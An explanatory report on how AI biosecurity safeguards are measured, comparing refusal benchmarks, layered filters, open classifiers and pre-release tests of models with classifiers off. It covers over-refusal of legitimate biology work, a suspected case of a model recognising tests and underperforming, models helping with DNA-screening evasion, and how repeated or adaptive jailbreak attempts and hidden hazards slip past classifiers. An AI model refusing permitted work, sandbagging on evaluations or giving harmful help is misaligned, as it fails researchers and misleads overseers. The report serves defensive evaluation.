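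Answering a dual-use request may not be a failure, because these requests have a plausible research purpose. A protein that binds to a toxin, for example, could become part of a treatment. The researchers therefore wrote 15 further requests with an explicitly harmful aim, which any well-protected model should refuse. They keep the wording private. Eight models refused at least 95% of the 75 attempts, while three refused only one each.

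Applied Scientific Intelligence later added Claude Opus 4.8 to its online leaderboard, *RefusalBench*, bringing the number of models listed as reliably refusing these requests to nine. The company had to replace two of the three judges for that model's test. The nine models refused between 3% (Grok 4.20) and 91% (Kimi K2.6) of benign requests. A researcher working on ordinary human proteins could use Grok 4.20 without much trouble but would find Kimi K2.6 nearly useless.

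### An index that combines both rates

RefusalBench summarises this difference with an index that statisticians call Youden's J:

Index = share of harmful requests refused − share of benign requests refused

A model scores 1 if it refuses every harmful request and no benign ones, and 0 if it refuses both kinds equally often, for example by refusing everything or nothing. On the leaderboard, Grok 4.20 refused 100% of the clearly harmful requests and 3% of the benign ones, for an index of 0.97. Kimi K2.6 also refused all the harmful requests, but its index was 0.09.

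Applied Scientific Intelligence calls this the paper's headline measure, but the paper mainly uses a version that replaces the 15 clearly harmful requests with the dual-use ones. The two versions rank the models differently.

| Model | Index with dual-use requests | Index with clearly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.677 | 0.677 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.379 | 0.064 |
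| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.132 | 0.922 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.038 | 0.085 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks eighth of the paper's 19 models by the first version and second by the other. It refused 96% of the clearly harmful requests but only 17% of the dual-use ones. Weidener and colleagues prefer the dual-use version because requests that describe the same task are harder to distinguish, which makes it a good test of how finely a model separates risk levels. The clearly harmful requests are better for counting safeguard failures because nearly everyone would agree that a model should refuse them, although there are only 15.

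The index also gives both kinds of error equal weight. If every reply other than a refusal counts as a failure, the formula is the same as:

Index = 1 − safeguard failure rate − over-refusal rate

A model that answers 10% of harmful requests and refuses no benign ones therefore gets the same 0.9 as a model that answers no harmful requests but refuses 10% of benign ones. Few developers would consider these models equally good when the requests concern weapons that could kill a great many people. In the table, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores well above Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the clearly harmful version, although Gemini answered three of the 75 harmful attempts and Sonnet answered none. Publishing the two error rates separately lets readers decide how much each error matters.

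An overall refusal rate is even less informative, because it also rises when a model refuses more benign requests. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 75% of the 141 requests and Opus 4.7 refused 91%, but both versions refused all of the dual-use and clearly harmful requests. Most of the increase came from benign requests, where refusals rose from 33% to 77%.

### Hazards that the request does not mention

In the tests so far, a model can usually recognize the danger from the request alone. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) includes 46 tasks in which the request looks like normal research and the hazard becomes clear only after analysis of an attached data file. It pairs these with 61 routine tasks adapted from published studies, many of which mention pathogens or toxins for legitimate reasons.

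The researchers tested AI agents, which are models that can use tools and work through a task in several steps. They made 16 agents by combining ten models with different harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools. Each agent attempted every task three times. A judge model read the full record of each run, because an agent may start a task and decline halfway through.

Refusal rates ranged from 1% to 62% on the tasks with hidden hazards and from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks. Even the system that refused the hazardous tasks most often went ahead in more than a third of its attempts. Nearly every system refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones, and would therefore have a negative score on RefusalBench's index.

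Systems that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more dangerous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that most refusals were responses to a request's wording rather than the result of analyzing the biology. Most refusals came from the providers' filters, before the agent started work. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model itself declined another 4%.

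An agent can fail on a hidden hazard because it didn't notice the danger or because it noticed and helped anyway. Better refusal training could correct the second problem, but the first requires better biological analysis. To distinguish them, the researchers also asked the agents to judge whether each task was acceptable and explain why. An agent passed a dangerous task only if it rejected the task and named at least one of the risks that a human reviewer had assigned. GPT-5.5 and Grok models passed 14.5–19.6% of the time, whereas they refused 13% of the time when simply given the task. This is weak evidence that reasoning helps, because the filters blocked so many of these requests that few runs were left to analyse.

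Some of the many refusals on routine tasks may be correct. Wintermute and colleagues stress that these tasks are not perfectly safe and that each developer may choose a different limit. But they clearly think current limits are too strict. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* says "refusal-first" behaviour disrupts legitimate work, and quotes one of the benchmark's authors describing his daily experience with frontier AI as "one of frustration".

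### Why the rankings differ

The three benchmarks apply the word "refusal" to different situations.

| | BioTIER | RefusalBench | BioSecBench-Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the danger is | In the question | In the target protein, or in an openly harmful aim | In an attached file |
| What counts as a failure | A reply with the specific information requested | Full or partial help | Any attempt to complete the task |
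| Treatment of partial help | Failure | Recorded separately, but not as a refusal | Failure |
| Treatment of missing output | Usually a refusal | A refusal under one of two definitions | Not a refusal |
| What counts as an over-refusal | Refusing a question that everyone should be able to ask | Refusing a task about an ordinary human protein | Refusing a published type of analysis, though some refusals may be defensible |

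BioSecBench-Refusal counts runs that produced no usable result, about 10% of the total, as non-refusals. This makes the systems look somewhat less cautious than they would if these runs were left out.

BioTIER and RefusalBench both tested several of the same models in spring 2026, and the results show how much a model's ranking depends on the test. The BioTIER figures below come from the first runs.

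| Model | Harmful and borderline requests refused, BioTIER | Clearly harmful requests refused, RefusalBench | Benign requests refused, BioTIER | Benign requests refused, RefusalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 100% | 23.7% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 100% | 21.3% | 76.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 100% | 2–5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 100% | About 2% or less | 57.9% |
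| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 96.0% | About 2% or less | 3.8% |

GPT-5.5 hardly ever refused a legitimate question in BioTIER but refused more than half of the benign tasks in RefusalBench. The most likely reason is that BioTIER's legitimate questions, which cover 24 areas of biology, are often short and conceptual, while RefusalBench's tasks involve detailed help with protein design. Someone who wants explanations may therefore see far fewer refusals than someone who designs enzymes.

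The models score almost the same on the dangerous requests in RefusalBench but very differently on those in BioTIER. The 15 requests in RefusalBench are openly harmful, so they mainly identify models with very weak safeguards. The 398 in BioTIER include many that a scientist might ask, and developers disagree about whether the public should get answers to those.

The standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request can also affect its failure rate. RefusalBench told every model that it was a helpful computational biology assistant. Weidener and colleagues also tried four other instructions with five of the models on a smaller set of requests. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Claude models, but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the three models from other developers. Two teams using different instructions could therefore publish very different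 failure rates for the same model and requests.

### Refusals in system cards

Developers also run their own refusal tests. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a harmless response rate, the share of harmful requests where the reply did not facilitate the harm. A safe redirection therefore counts as a success even without an explicit refusal. The requests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages.

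Opus 5 responded harmlessly 96.34% of the time when developers accessed it directly without standing instructions, and 98.54% of the time in Anthropic's consumer app, so its safeguard failure rates were 3.66% and 1.46%. Its over-refusal rates were 0.09% and 0.47%. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra monitoring and filters that protect the finished product, so the results mainly reflect how the model itself responds.

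These overall figures are very weak evidence about biology. Anthropic attributes Opus 5's slightly lower harmless rate mainly to questions about illegal substances and eating disorders, and gives no separate single-request rate for biological weapons alongside them. If biological weapons were one of 16 equally large areas, an overall failure rate of 3.66% would be compatible with any failure rate from 0% to about 59% in that area. The true rate is probably near the low end, because recent Claude models rarely answered the clearly harmful requests in RefusalBench.

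Tests of longer conversations are a partial exception, because Anthropic scores each risk area separately. It has another Claude model play a user who gradually steers the conversation towards harm, and grades each conversation with a rubric for that risk area. Because the rubrics differ, Anthropic warns against comparing scores between areas.

The over-refusal rates in system cards can also look surprisingly low to biologists. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports a rate of 0.35% without standing instructions. The same model refused between 11% and 14% of legitimate biology questions in BioTIER and 57% of benign tasks on the RefusalBench leaderboard. Anthropic's figure averages over many subjects unrelated to biology and excludes the production filters, which caused most of the refusals in BioSecBench-Refusal. Biology-specific refusal rates for both harmful and legitimate requests, with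 and without the filters, would be much more informative for biologists and biosecurity experts.

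## How are safeguards tested as a whole system?

To test safeguards as a whole system, testers send harmful requests to the finished product, then switch off some of its protections and send the requests again. The model is trained to refuse such requests. Filters, account monitoring and access rules can stop those it would still answer, but each of these can also fail. Testers therefore have to report any safeguard failure rate together with which safeguards were on and which were off.

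The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, separates model-level safeguards from system-level ones. Developers build model-level safeguards into the model through training, while system-level safeguards monitor or restrict the model's inputs and outputs without changing the model.

### The path of one harmful request

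When someone asks a chatbot to find the mistakes in a plan for producing a dangerous virus, many products use an input classifier that screens the request and can block it before the model answers. The classifier works best when the wording makes the danger obvious. It can miss a hazard in an attached file, or a purpose that becomes clear only over several messages. The Frontier Model Forum warns that it may also block many legitimate scientific questions.

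If the request gets through, the model itself may refuse. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes training models to refuse openly harmful requests. For questions with both good and bad uses, the models should give general insights that help an expert but omit the detail a novice would need. A model can misjudge which kind of request it has received. Refusal training also leaves the model's knowledge intact, so a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals, can still make it answer.

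An output classifier then checks the answer. It can catch a harmful answer even when the request looked innocent, but only if it detects the danger in technical text. The toxin study by Quan and colleagues showed that language models are often poor at this.

Account review covers a user's behaviour over time. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that OpenAI concluded someone would need to ask questions for weeks or months to make a biological weapon. The company therefore looks for patterns of prolonged misuse as well as single dangerous questions. A suspicious exchange triggers an automated review and, if necessary, a human one. OpenAI may then suspend the account and, in egregious cases, tell the police. But a review can come too late to stop the first harmful answer, and it may not connect activity spread across several accounts.

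Something like this seems to have happened with ChatGPT. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* relays a Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of users had asked for such help since summer 2025. Some received step-by-step guides that, according to OpenAI employees, a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not inform the authorities, which the law does not require. Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model* adds that the safeguards blocked most of the requests. We can't calculate a failure rate without the number of answered requests and an expert's check of the guides. But the case does show that accounts are sometimes reviewed only after the other layers have failed.

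Access rules determine which of these layers apply to a user. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, is open only to approved organisations and lacks some of Fable's filters. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists trust-based access among the safeguards for a model that OpenAI tested on drug chemistry and genomics. Such rules can fail if the developer approves the wrong person or if an approved user has bad intentions. Strict identity checks can also keep out legitimate researchers.

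### How much does another layer add?

The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining imperfect safeguards that fail independently of each other. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of harmful requests and the model answers 10% of them. If the two failures are unrelated, only 0.5% of requests get past both:

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

But if the model would answer every request that fools the classifier, 5% get through and the model's refusals add no protection. This is a realistic worry for hidden hazards. Wintermute and colleagues found that most refusals in BioSecBench-Refusal were responses to a request's wording, and two layers that both rely on wording will tend to miss the same cases.

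Account review reduces risk by limiting how many times an attacker can try. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the other layers, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer suspends the account after ten attempts, the chance is about 10%. A test that sends each request once, from an account that nobody reviews, can't measure this benefit.

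### GPT-6.2 Astra with and without its filters

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much a result can depend on the configuration. SecureBio received access to OpenAI's new model on 26 October 2026, three weeks before its public release. SecureBio tested several versions of the same underlying model, some with all the safeguards customers would get and some with the biological classifiers off. It also tested a "railfree" (helpful-only) version without filters.

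One of the tests, Advanced Screening Evasion, measures whether an AI agent can get around the software that DNA suppliers use to check orders for dangerous sequences. A well-protected model should refuse to take part.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Trained refusals | Biological classifiers | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three versions with production safeguards | On | On | 100% |
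| Early version with classifiers off | On | Off | 2.1% |
| Updated version with classifiers off | On | Off | 100% |
| Railfree version | Off | Off | 0% |

The early version with classifiers off behaved almost like the railfree one, despite its refusal training. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings to OpenAI on 30 October and received updated versions a week later. With the classifiers still off, the updated version refused every request.

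The early version's safeguard failure rate was 97.9% if every reply other than a refusal counts as harmful help. That standard may be slightly too strict, because in some cases the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one before continuing. SecureBio accepts that this can reduce the direct risk, but warns that a user could still apply the resulting advice to a harmful sequence.

Testing only the production versions would have shown a 100% refusal rate throughout and missed the problem, because the classifiers blocked the requests whatever the model would have done. The model's weakness matters when the classifiers fail, or when OpenAI turns them off for a trusted customer. If the classifiers missed one such request in 100, the early model would have helped with nearly 1% of requests, but a test of 48 requests would have had about a 62% chance of finding no failures.

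The number of requests also limits what we can conclude from a perfect score. A refusal rate of 2.1% requires at least 47 requests. If SecureBio made 48 requests and the updated version refused them all, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. A larger test would narrow this range.

The updated version's result also covers only one kind of task. OpenAI knew which behaviour SecureBio had found before it supplied the new version, so the result shows that OpenAI corrected this behaviour, but is less informative about other harmful tasks that the same weakness might have affected.

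Testing one task is not enough, because a model can refuse it every time and still answer a third of the dangerous questions in another test. This happened with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a launch candidate that refused the screening task outright. After the model's limited release in June 2026, SecureBio gave it the broader BioTIER test. The model refused 66% of the high-risk questions, while the best models refused more than 90%, and it answered 99% of the safe ones.

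### Capability barely changed

The corresponding version of GPT-6 Astra, the previous flagship, had refused the screening task every time with its classifiers off. The two models were much closer in ability, with the railfree versions of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra scoring 72.8% and 69.8% on the task, respectively.

| Measure on the screening task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the railfree version | 72.8% | 69.8% |
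| Refusals with classifiers off, first version tested | 100% | 2.1% |
| Refusals with classifiers off, updated version | Does not apply | 100% |

The collapse in refusals was not predictable from the capability scores. SecureBio's other capability results also showed no clear jump. The early version with classifiers off scored about 61% on a test of virology troubleshooting, about three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra and far above the experts' 21.6%. It improved slightly on questions about human pathogens but did worse on molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. In another test, the railfree version rebuilt published biological AI tools and reached 77.9% to 106.6% of the reference performance, depending on the task.

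SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its knowledge scores. It explains that the scores describe performance on the questions a model answered, not the help users get from the protected product. A model that refused most questions could still score highly by answering the rest correctly.

A high score on the screening task does not necessarily mean that a model would be of practical help to an attacker either. The railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol set a record on this task in June, but SecureBio judged that a malicious actor would find the model's approach inconvenient to carry out. It also beat only certain screening systems.

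### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI tests the model separately from the product too. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in long conversations. The company ran these tests without its production safeguards and states that the tests measure only one layer of protection. An ordinary user should therefore find it harder to get harmful help than these results suggest.

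Some tests used a fixed set of attacks covering biology, violence and cybersecurity. Another model wrote the attacks, and half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. This helps show whether the model learned to resist attacks in general or only the kinds it was trained on. In a second set of tests, the attacker could adapt to the model's answers, and OpenAI counted the model as passing only if it gave no unsafe help in any attempt.

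OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to be stricter with users whom its systems flag as potentially high-risk, refusing a broader range of questions whose answers have both good and bad uses. The model's refusals therefore depend partly on account review, and its failure rate can differ between users. A tester with a new account may never encounter the stricter behaviour.

OpenAI released its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) with the new model on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted the refusal boundaries "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". This may be the correction SecureBio saw, but the two accounts differ in two ways. Jailbreak resistance concerns attempts to trick a model into answering, whereas SecureBio's finding concerned the model's response to the harmful task itself. OpenAI also describes a weakness it observed itself, not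 one that SecureBio found and reported to it.

OpenAI classified GPT-6.2 Astra as High in biological and chemical capability, one level below Critical, and says it has begun preparing for a model that crosses the Critical threshold. It also says that trusted access applies only to an approved field and use, and that monitoring and limits on the most dangerous help remain in place. A customer approved for one kind of work should therefore not get an unrestricted model. Testing this would require another configuration, with an approved account and its relaxed filters.

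The blogger suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised some of the biological tests as tests and underperformed on them, and sees possible signs of this in its answers to SecureBio. OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. A model that recognises a refusal test might behave more cautiously than it would with a real customer. The early version's 2.1% refusal rate does not look like an attempt to seem safe, but the updated version's 100% could be harder to interpret if the model can tell that it is being tested.

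### How well do open classifiers work?

Leading developers rarely disclose how often each of their filters fails. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports a test of six classifiers that anyone can download, including Meta's Llama Guard 4 and Mistral's newly released Shieldstral. LatchBio ran each classifier three times on 33 hazardous and 40 routine tasks from BioSecBench-Refusal and used the majority result for each task.

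| Classifier | Hazardous tasks flagged | Routine tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Shieldstral, strictest setting | 24% | More than 50% |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |
| Shieldstral, setting with the most correct verdicts | 0% | 0% |

A classifier that flagged tasks at random would flag roughly equal shares of both kinds. Of the classifiers in the table, only Llama Guard 4 did better. Its lead of 21 percentage points has a 95% interval from about 0 to 42, so even this result could be mostly luck, given how few tasks there were.

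Overall accuracy is a poor way to compare these classifiers. Because 40 of the 73 tasks were routine, a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 55% of the time. Llama Guard 4 was right only about 58% of the time, although it caught three quarters of the hazards. LatchBio reports an accuracy of about 28% for Nemotron, but the two rates in the table imply about 52%, so the separate rates are the better basis for comparison.

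Adjusting the settings did not make Shieldstral effective. It gives each request a danger score, and the user chooses the score at which to block. On average, it rated routine tasks as more dangerous than hazardous ones, so a stricter cutoff mostly blocked more legitimate research.

The classifiers often reacted to disease names. Five of the six flagged a project to control malaria, and four flagged an Ebola diagnostic test. Llama Guard 4 has a category that includes biological weapons, but across the repeated runs it used this category 34 times for routine tasks and only three times for hazardous ones. It flagged most of the real hazards as misuse of computer code instead. A classifier that flags a hazard for the wrong reason may miss the same hazard when no code is involved.

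OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard classifier shows its reasoning, which often mentioned that a task could have both good and bad uses. It still concluded that the task was harmless in 84% of the runs on hazardous tasks. Its reasoning was typically more than twice as long on the hazardous tasks it judged correctly as on those it got wrong. Longer reasoning did not help with routine tasks, where the wrong verdicts had the longest explanations.

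These results weaken the case for protecting a freely downloadable model by putting one of these classifiers in front of it. But the hazards were hidden, and the classifiers would probably do better with openly harmful requests. Several of the classifiers were not trained specifically on biological threats. They also had to read long genetic sequences as plain text, without tools to analyse them, and one sometimes produced gibberish instead of a verdict. LatchBio stresses that it tested only input classifiers, which are one part of the systems that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic use.

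A complete system can do better on this kind of task. LatchBio separately tested xAI's Grok 4.6 and found that it recognised attempts to conceal a threat. It also distinguished hazardous from routine work in two areas of virus research more reliably than the other models tested.

### What outside testers publish

Outside testers can find problems that a developer missed, but they depend on the developer for access. OpenAI disabled its biological filters for SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, and SecureBio had the same access to two early versions of GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026. This let SecureBio examine the models more deeply. SecureBio also tested the production versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, which let it distinguish the model's refusals from the classifiers' blocks.

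SecureBio publishes its testing dates, the model versions it tested and how often they refused. OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the models' full ability, but SecureBio kept control of the methods. SecureBio's general rules also commit it to saying publicly if it considers its access insufficient. It accepts money from companies for some assessments and discloses this, but payment never depends on the result. These rules let readers see what kind of access a favourable finding was based on, but they do not remove every conflict of interest, since a tester still needs companies to invite it back.

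The public learns less from government institutes. In its 2025 account of biological safeguards, OpenAI named the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation as partners but reported no results from their work. The US centre spent a week questioning Claude Opus 4.5, but that also produced almost no public findings. Governments may learn a good deal from such tests, but people outside government cannot use the results to compare models.

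There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it would withhold details that could help people get around its safeguards. When two pandemic scientists questioned a railfree GPT-6.2 Astra, the team worked in a secure environment and shared no details outside the group. According to the passage Turner quotes, even describing specific findings could draw attention to harmful biological ideas. OpenAI published the experts' general verdict instead.

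Finding testers with the right expertise is another obstacle. According to OpenAI, most people skilled at breaking safeguards can't judge whether a biological answer is dangerous, while most biologists have little experience attacking AI systems. The company pairs the two groups for its most sophisticated tests. A report that no attack succeeded is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who tried and for how long.

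For each configuration tested, developers could publish the number of attempts, the testers' expertise and the time they had, how many attempts each layer stopped, and how many produced harmful help. This would show whether a product depends on a single layer without revealing dangerous requests or successful methods to attackers.

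## When does a lower safeguard failure rate show that a newer model is safer?

A lower safeguard failure rate is good evidence of better safeguards if testers gave both models the same requests in the same configuration and graded the replies the same way. But the newer model is safer overall only if the harm each failure could do hasn't grown by more than the failure rate has fallen.

Suppose testers send the same 300 harmful requests to an old model and a new one, with every filter on, and the same judges grade all the replies. The old model gives harmful help 12 times and the new one three times, so the failure rate falls from 4% to 1%. If the models failed on entirely different requests, equally good safeguards would produce a split at least this uneven about 3.5% of the time. If the old model also failed on all three requests that the new one got wrong, that figure drops to about 0.4%.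 A fall from three failures to one would be very weak evidence that the new model is safer, because equally good safeguards would produce a gap that large or larger at least half the time.

The two models have to be tested in the same configuration, because comparing an old model without filters to a new one with filters mostly measures the effect of the filters. SecureBio tests models both with and without filters, in line with AEF-1, a standard for outside testers that it helped write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum.

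### Rare failures

A test can easily miss a rare failure. If a model's true failure rate is *r* and testers make *n* independent attempts, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *r* at which this chance drops to 5%, roughly 3/*n*. After 300 attempts without a failure, the true rate could still be about 1%.

| Attempts, all without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate (95% bound) | Harmful answers this would mean per 100,000 harmful requests |
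|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

If two models both pass 300 attempts without a failure, the test can't show which is safer, even if one is ten times as likely to fail as the other. As safeguards improve, tests need more attempts to show further progress. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, comparing failure rates of 10% and 5% takes about 430 attempts per model, while comparing 1% and 0.5% takes about 4,700.

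Sending the same request many times does not fully solve this problem. If testers send 30 requests ten times each, and the model nearly always treats a given request the same way, the 300 attempts provide little more information than 30 would. The upper bound on the failure rate is then closer to 10% than to 1%.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to use a small test to forecast failures across the far larger number of requests a model will receive after release. Researchers estimate the chance that each test request will produce the unwanted behaviour, including chances too small to show up in a few attempts, and then extrapolate from the riskiest requests. This works only if the test requests resemble the later ones. The paper suggests drawing test requests from past use or a small trial release, which is reasonable for ordinary users but less so for attackers,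 who may invent new methods. The forecast is most useful as a warning that a test with no failures was too small.

### Repeated attempts

A safeguard with a low failure rate per attempt still protects poorly against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 63% (1 − 0.99^100), and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives about 98% after 400. The paper also warns that applying this formula to a success rate averaged across many requests generally gives the wrong answer, because some requests are much more likely to succeed than others.

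The three models in the table all have an average failure rate of 1%. An attacker either picks one harmful request at random and sends it 100 times, or sends 100 different requests once each.

| How the 1% average arises | At least one success, same request 100 times | At least one success, 100 different requests |
|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance | 63% | 63% |
| One request in ten has a 10% chance, the rest have none | 10% | 63% |
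| One request in 100 always works, the rest never do | 1% | 63% |

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) separates the same two cases mathematically by letting the chance of success vary from request to request. The third model is much safer than the first against an attacker who needs one particular answer. It is also easier for a developer to fix, because its failures are concentrated in a few requests that testers can find.

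Attempts also aren't independent when attackers learn from refusals. If someone's chance of success is 1% on each of the first 50 attempts and 5% on each of the next 50, the chance of at least one success is 95%, compared with 63% if it had stayed at 1% throughout.

Some testers report the share of all attempts that succeeded and others the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded, so their rates are not comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) likens a comparison between the best of 392 attempts and a single attempt to one between two-year survival with a treatment and three-year survival without it. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of succeeding and testers made 392 attempts per request, the failure rate would be 1% by the first method and 98% by the second. A developer could therefore make a new model look much safer just by switching from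 the second method to the first.

### When the test changes

A rate can also fall because the requests have become easier. Suppose a model fails on 20% of difficult requests and 1% of easy ones. With 50 difficult requests and 150 easy ones, its failure rate is about 5.8%. If the next version of the test has 20 difficult requests and 180 easy ones, the same model's failure rate is 2.9%. Developers often have good reasons to replace old requests, but they can run the older model on the new set too, or report separately on the requests that both versions share.

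A model's score may also improve because its developer trained it on the test. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge this risk for BioTIER and withheld some requests to detect it. A model that does much better on the released requests than on the withheld ones was probably trained on the released ones. BioTIER also doesn't test jailbreaks, long conversations or languages other than English, so a model could improve on it while becoming easier to misuse through any of them.

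Grading errors matter most when failures are rare. A judge may miss real failures and wrongly flag harmless replies, so the rate it reports is:

Reported rate = true rate × share of real failures caught + (1 − true rate) × share of harmless replies wrongly flagged

If a judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, a model with a true failure rate of 1% gets a reported rate of 2.9%. A successor with half the true rate gets 2.4%, so the reported rate falls by only about 15%. Wrongly flagged replies distort the results more when testers repeat each request. If the judge wrongly flags just 1% of harmless replies and testers send each request 100 times, a model that never fails would still appear to fail at least once on 63% of requests.

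Grading disagreements are a practical problem when comparing the most cautious models. BioTIER's judge models disagreed on about 4% of graded replies, and Marshall and colleagues report similar agreement between human and model graders. That 4% is about as large as the failure rate of the best models in their test. Most of the disagreements probably concern ambiguous replies rather than plain refusals, but a difference of one percentage point between two such models could easily come from the grading.

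A change in writing style can also affect the grade. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports that answer length affected its three judge models differently. A newer model that writes shorter answers could therefore get a different failure rate while giving the same amount of help. To check for this, testers can have the same judge regrade both models' replies and ask specialists to review a sample, including some replies the judge graded as harmless.

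Even a perfectly graded test measures the safeguards only on the day it is run, as the shifts in BioTIER's scores showed. A developer can strengthen or loosen a filter without releasing a new model, even after publishing a good result. SecureBio's public tracker partly solves this problem by repeating the test over time.

### Fewer failures through more refusals

A developer can always lower the failure rate by making the model refuse more. Suppose a new version's failure rate falls from 4% to 2%, while its over-refusal rate rises from 5% to 20%. If 10 in every 10,000 biology requests are harmful, the change prevents an average of 0.2 harmful answers per 10,000 requests and blocks about 1,500 more legitimate requests. That might still be worthwhile if a single harmful answer could contribute to a catastrophe, but it doesn't show that the model has become better at distinguishing harmful requests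 from legitimate ones.

If the failure rate falls and the over-refusal rate stays about the same, as happened with Gemini 3.1 Pro in BioTIER, the safeguards have probably become more accurate. If the failure rate falls but the over-refusal rate rises, the developer may simply have chosen a stricter setting.

Whether extra refusals make a model safer also depends on which questions it refuses. Marshall and colleagues found that Anthropic's models refused conceptual questions as well as practical ones more often than other developers' models did. Refusing to explain an idea is likely to affect students and policy researchers, and may do less to stop an attacker than refusing to give detailed instructions.

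### Attackers who adapt

A fixed collection of attacks tends to make the newest model look safer than it is. Attackers have usually had months to find weaknesses in the old model, and methods that worked on it may fail on the new one until someone adjusts them. In a fairer test, equally skilled people spend the same amount of time attacking each model from scratch. This takes much more work than sending a list of requests, so a developer might reserve it for major releases.

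Attackers can also switch to another company's model. Marshall and colleagues counted how many of BioTIER's 398 harmful and borderline requests someone could get answered by combining models. The most permissive model, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 379 alone, and using six models raised the total only to 388. They also combined the July results of four leading closed models, which together answered around 60% of the requests. Claude Opus 4.8 added nothing to that total, so any improvement in its safeguards would have made no difference to someone with access to all four.

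The safeguards on Opus 4.8 are still useful. BioTIER does not check whether answers are accurate, and a weaker model may answer readily but get the biology wrong. Strong safeguards matter most on the models whose help is hardest to replace. Marshall and colleagues note that freely downloadable models still trail the best closed ones but are becoming more capable, so the safeguards offer this protection only until a permissive model catches up.

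RAND's (2026) strategy for AI-era biosecurity combines nine measures because no single safeguard can stop every attacker. Restricting access to information and materials may be enough to stop an individual with few resources. A well-funded group can work around these restrictions, so the strategy also relies on deterrence and on detecting suspicious patterns. A lower failure rate on one model may make little difference against such a group.

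### More harm per failure

So far, a lower rate has meant fewer harmful answers. But a newer model is usually more capable, so each harmful answer may also be more useful to an attacker. A simple formula combines the two:

Expected harm = number of harmful attempts × safeguard failure rate × average harm per failure

If the failure rate halves but the average harm per failure triples, expected harm becomes 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times what it was. The newer model is more dangerous to offer despite its improved safeguards. The failure rate would have to fall to a third of its old value to keep expected harm the same.

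The safeguard failure rate measures how often an attacker gets help. The critical failure count complements it by giving some idea of how useful unrestricted help would be, with a lower count meaning a more capable model. If the mean count fell from Mythos Preview's 4.3 to Anthropic's mark of 1.8 in a later model, protocols without a critical failure would become roughly twenty times as common, on the simplest assumptions.

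| Change in safeguard failure rate | Expected harm if harm per failure is unchanged | If it triples | If it rises twentyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| Falls by half | 0.5 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Falls to a tenth | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Falls to a twentieth | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 |

In the last column, a developer could cut the safeguard failure rate by 90% and still release a model with twice the expected harm of the old one.

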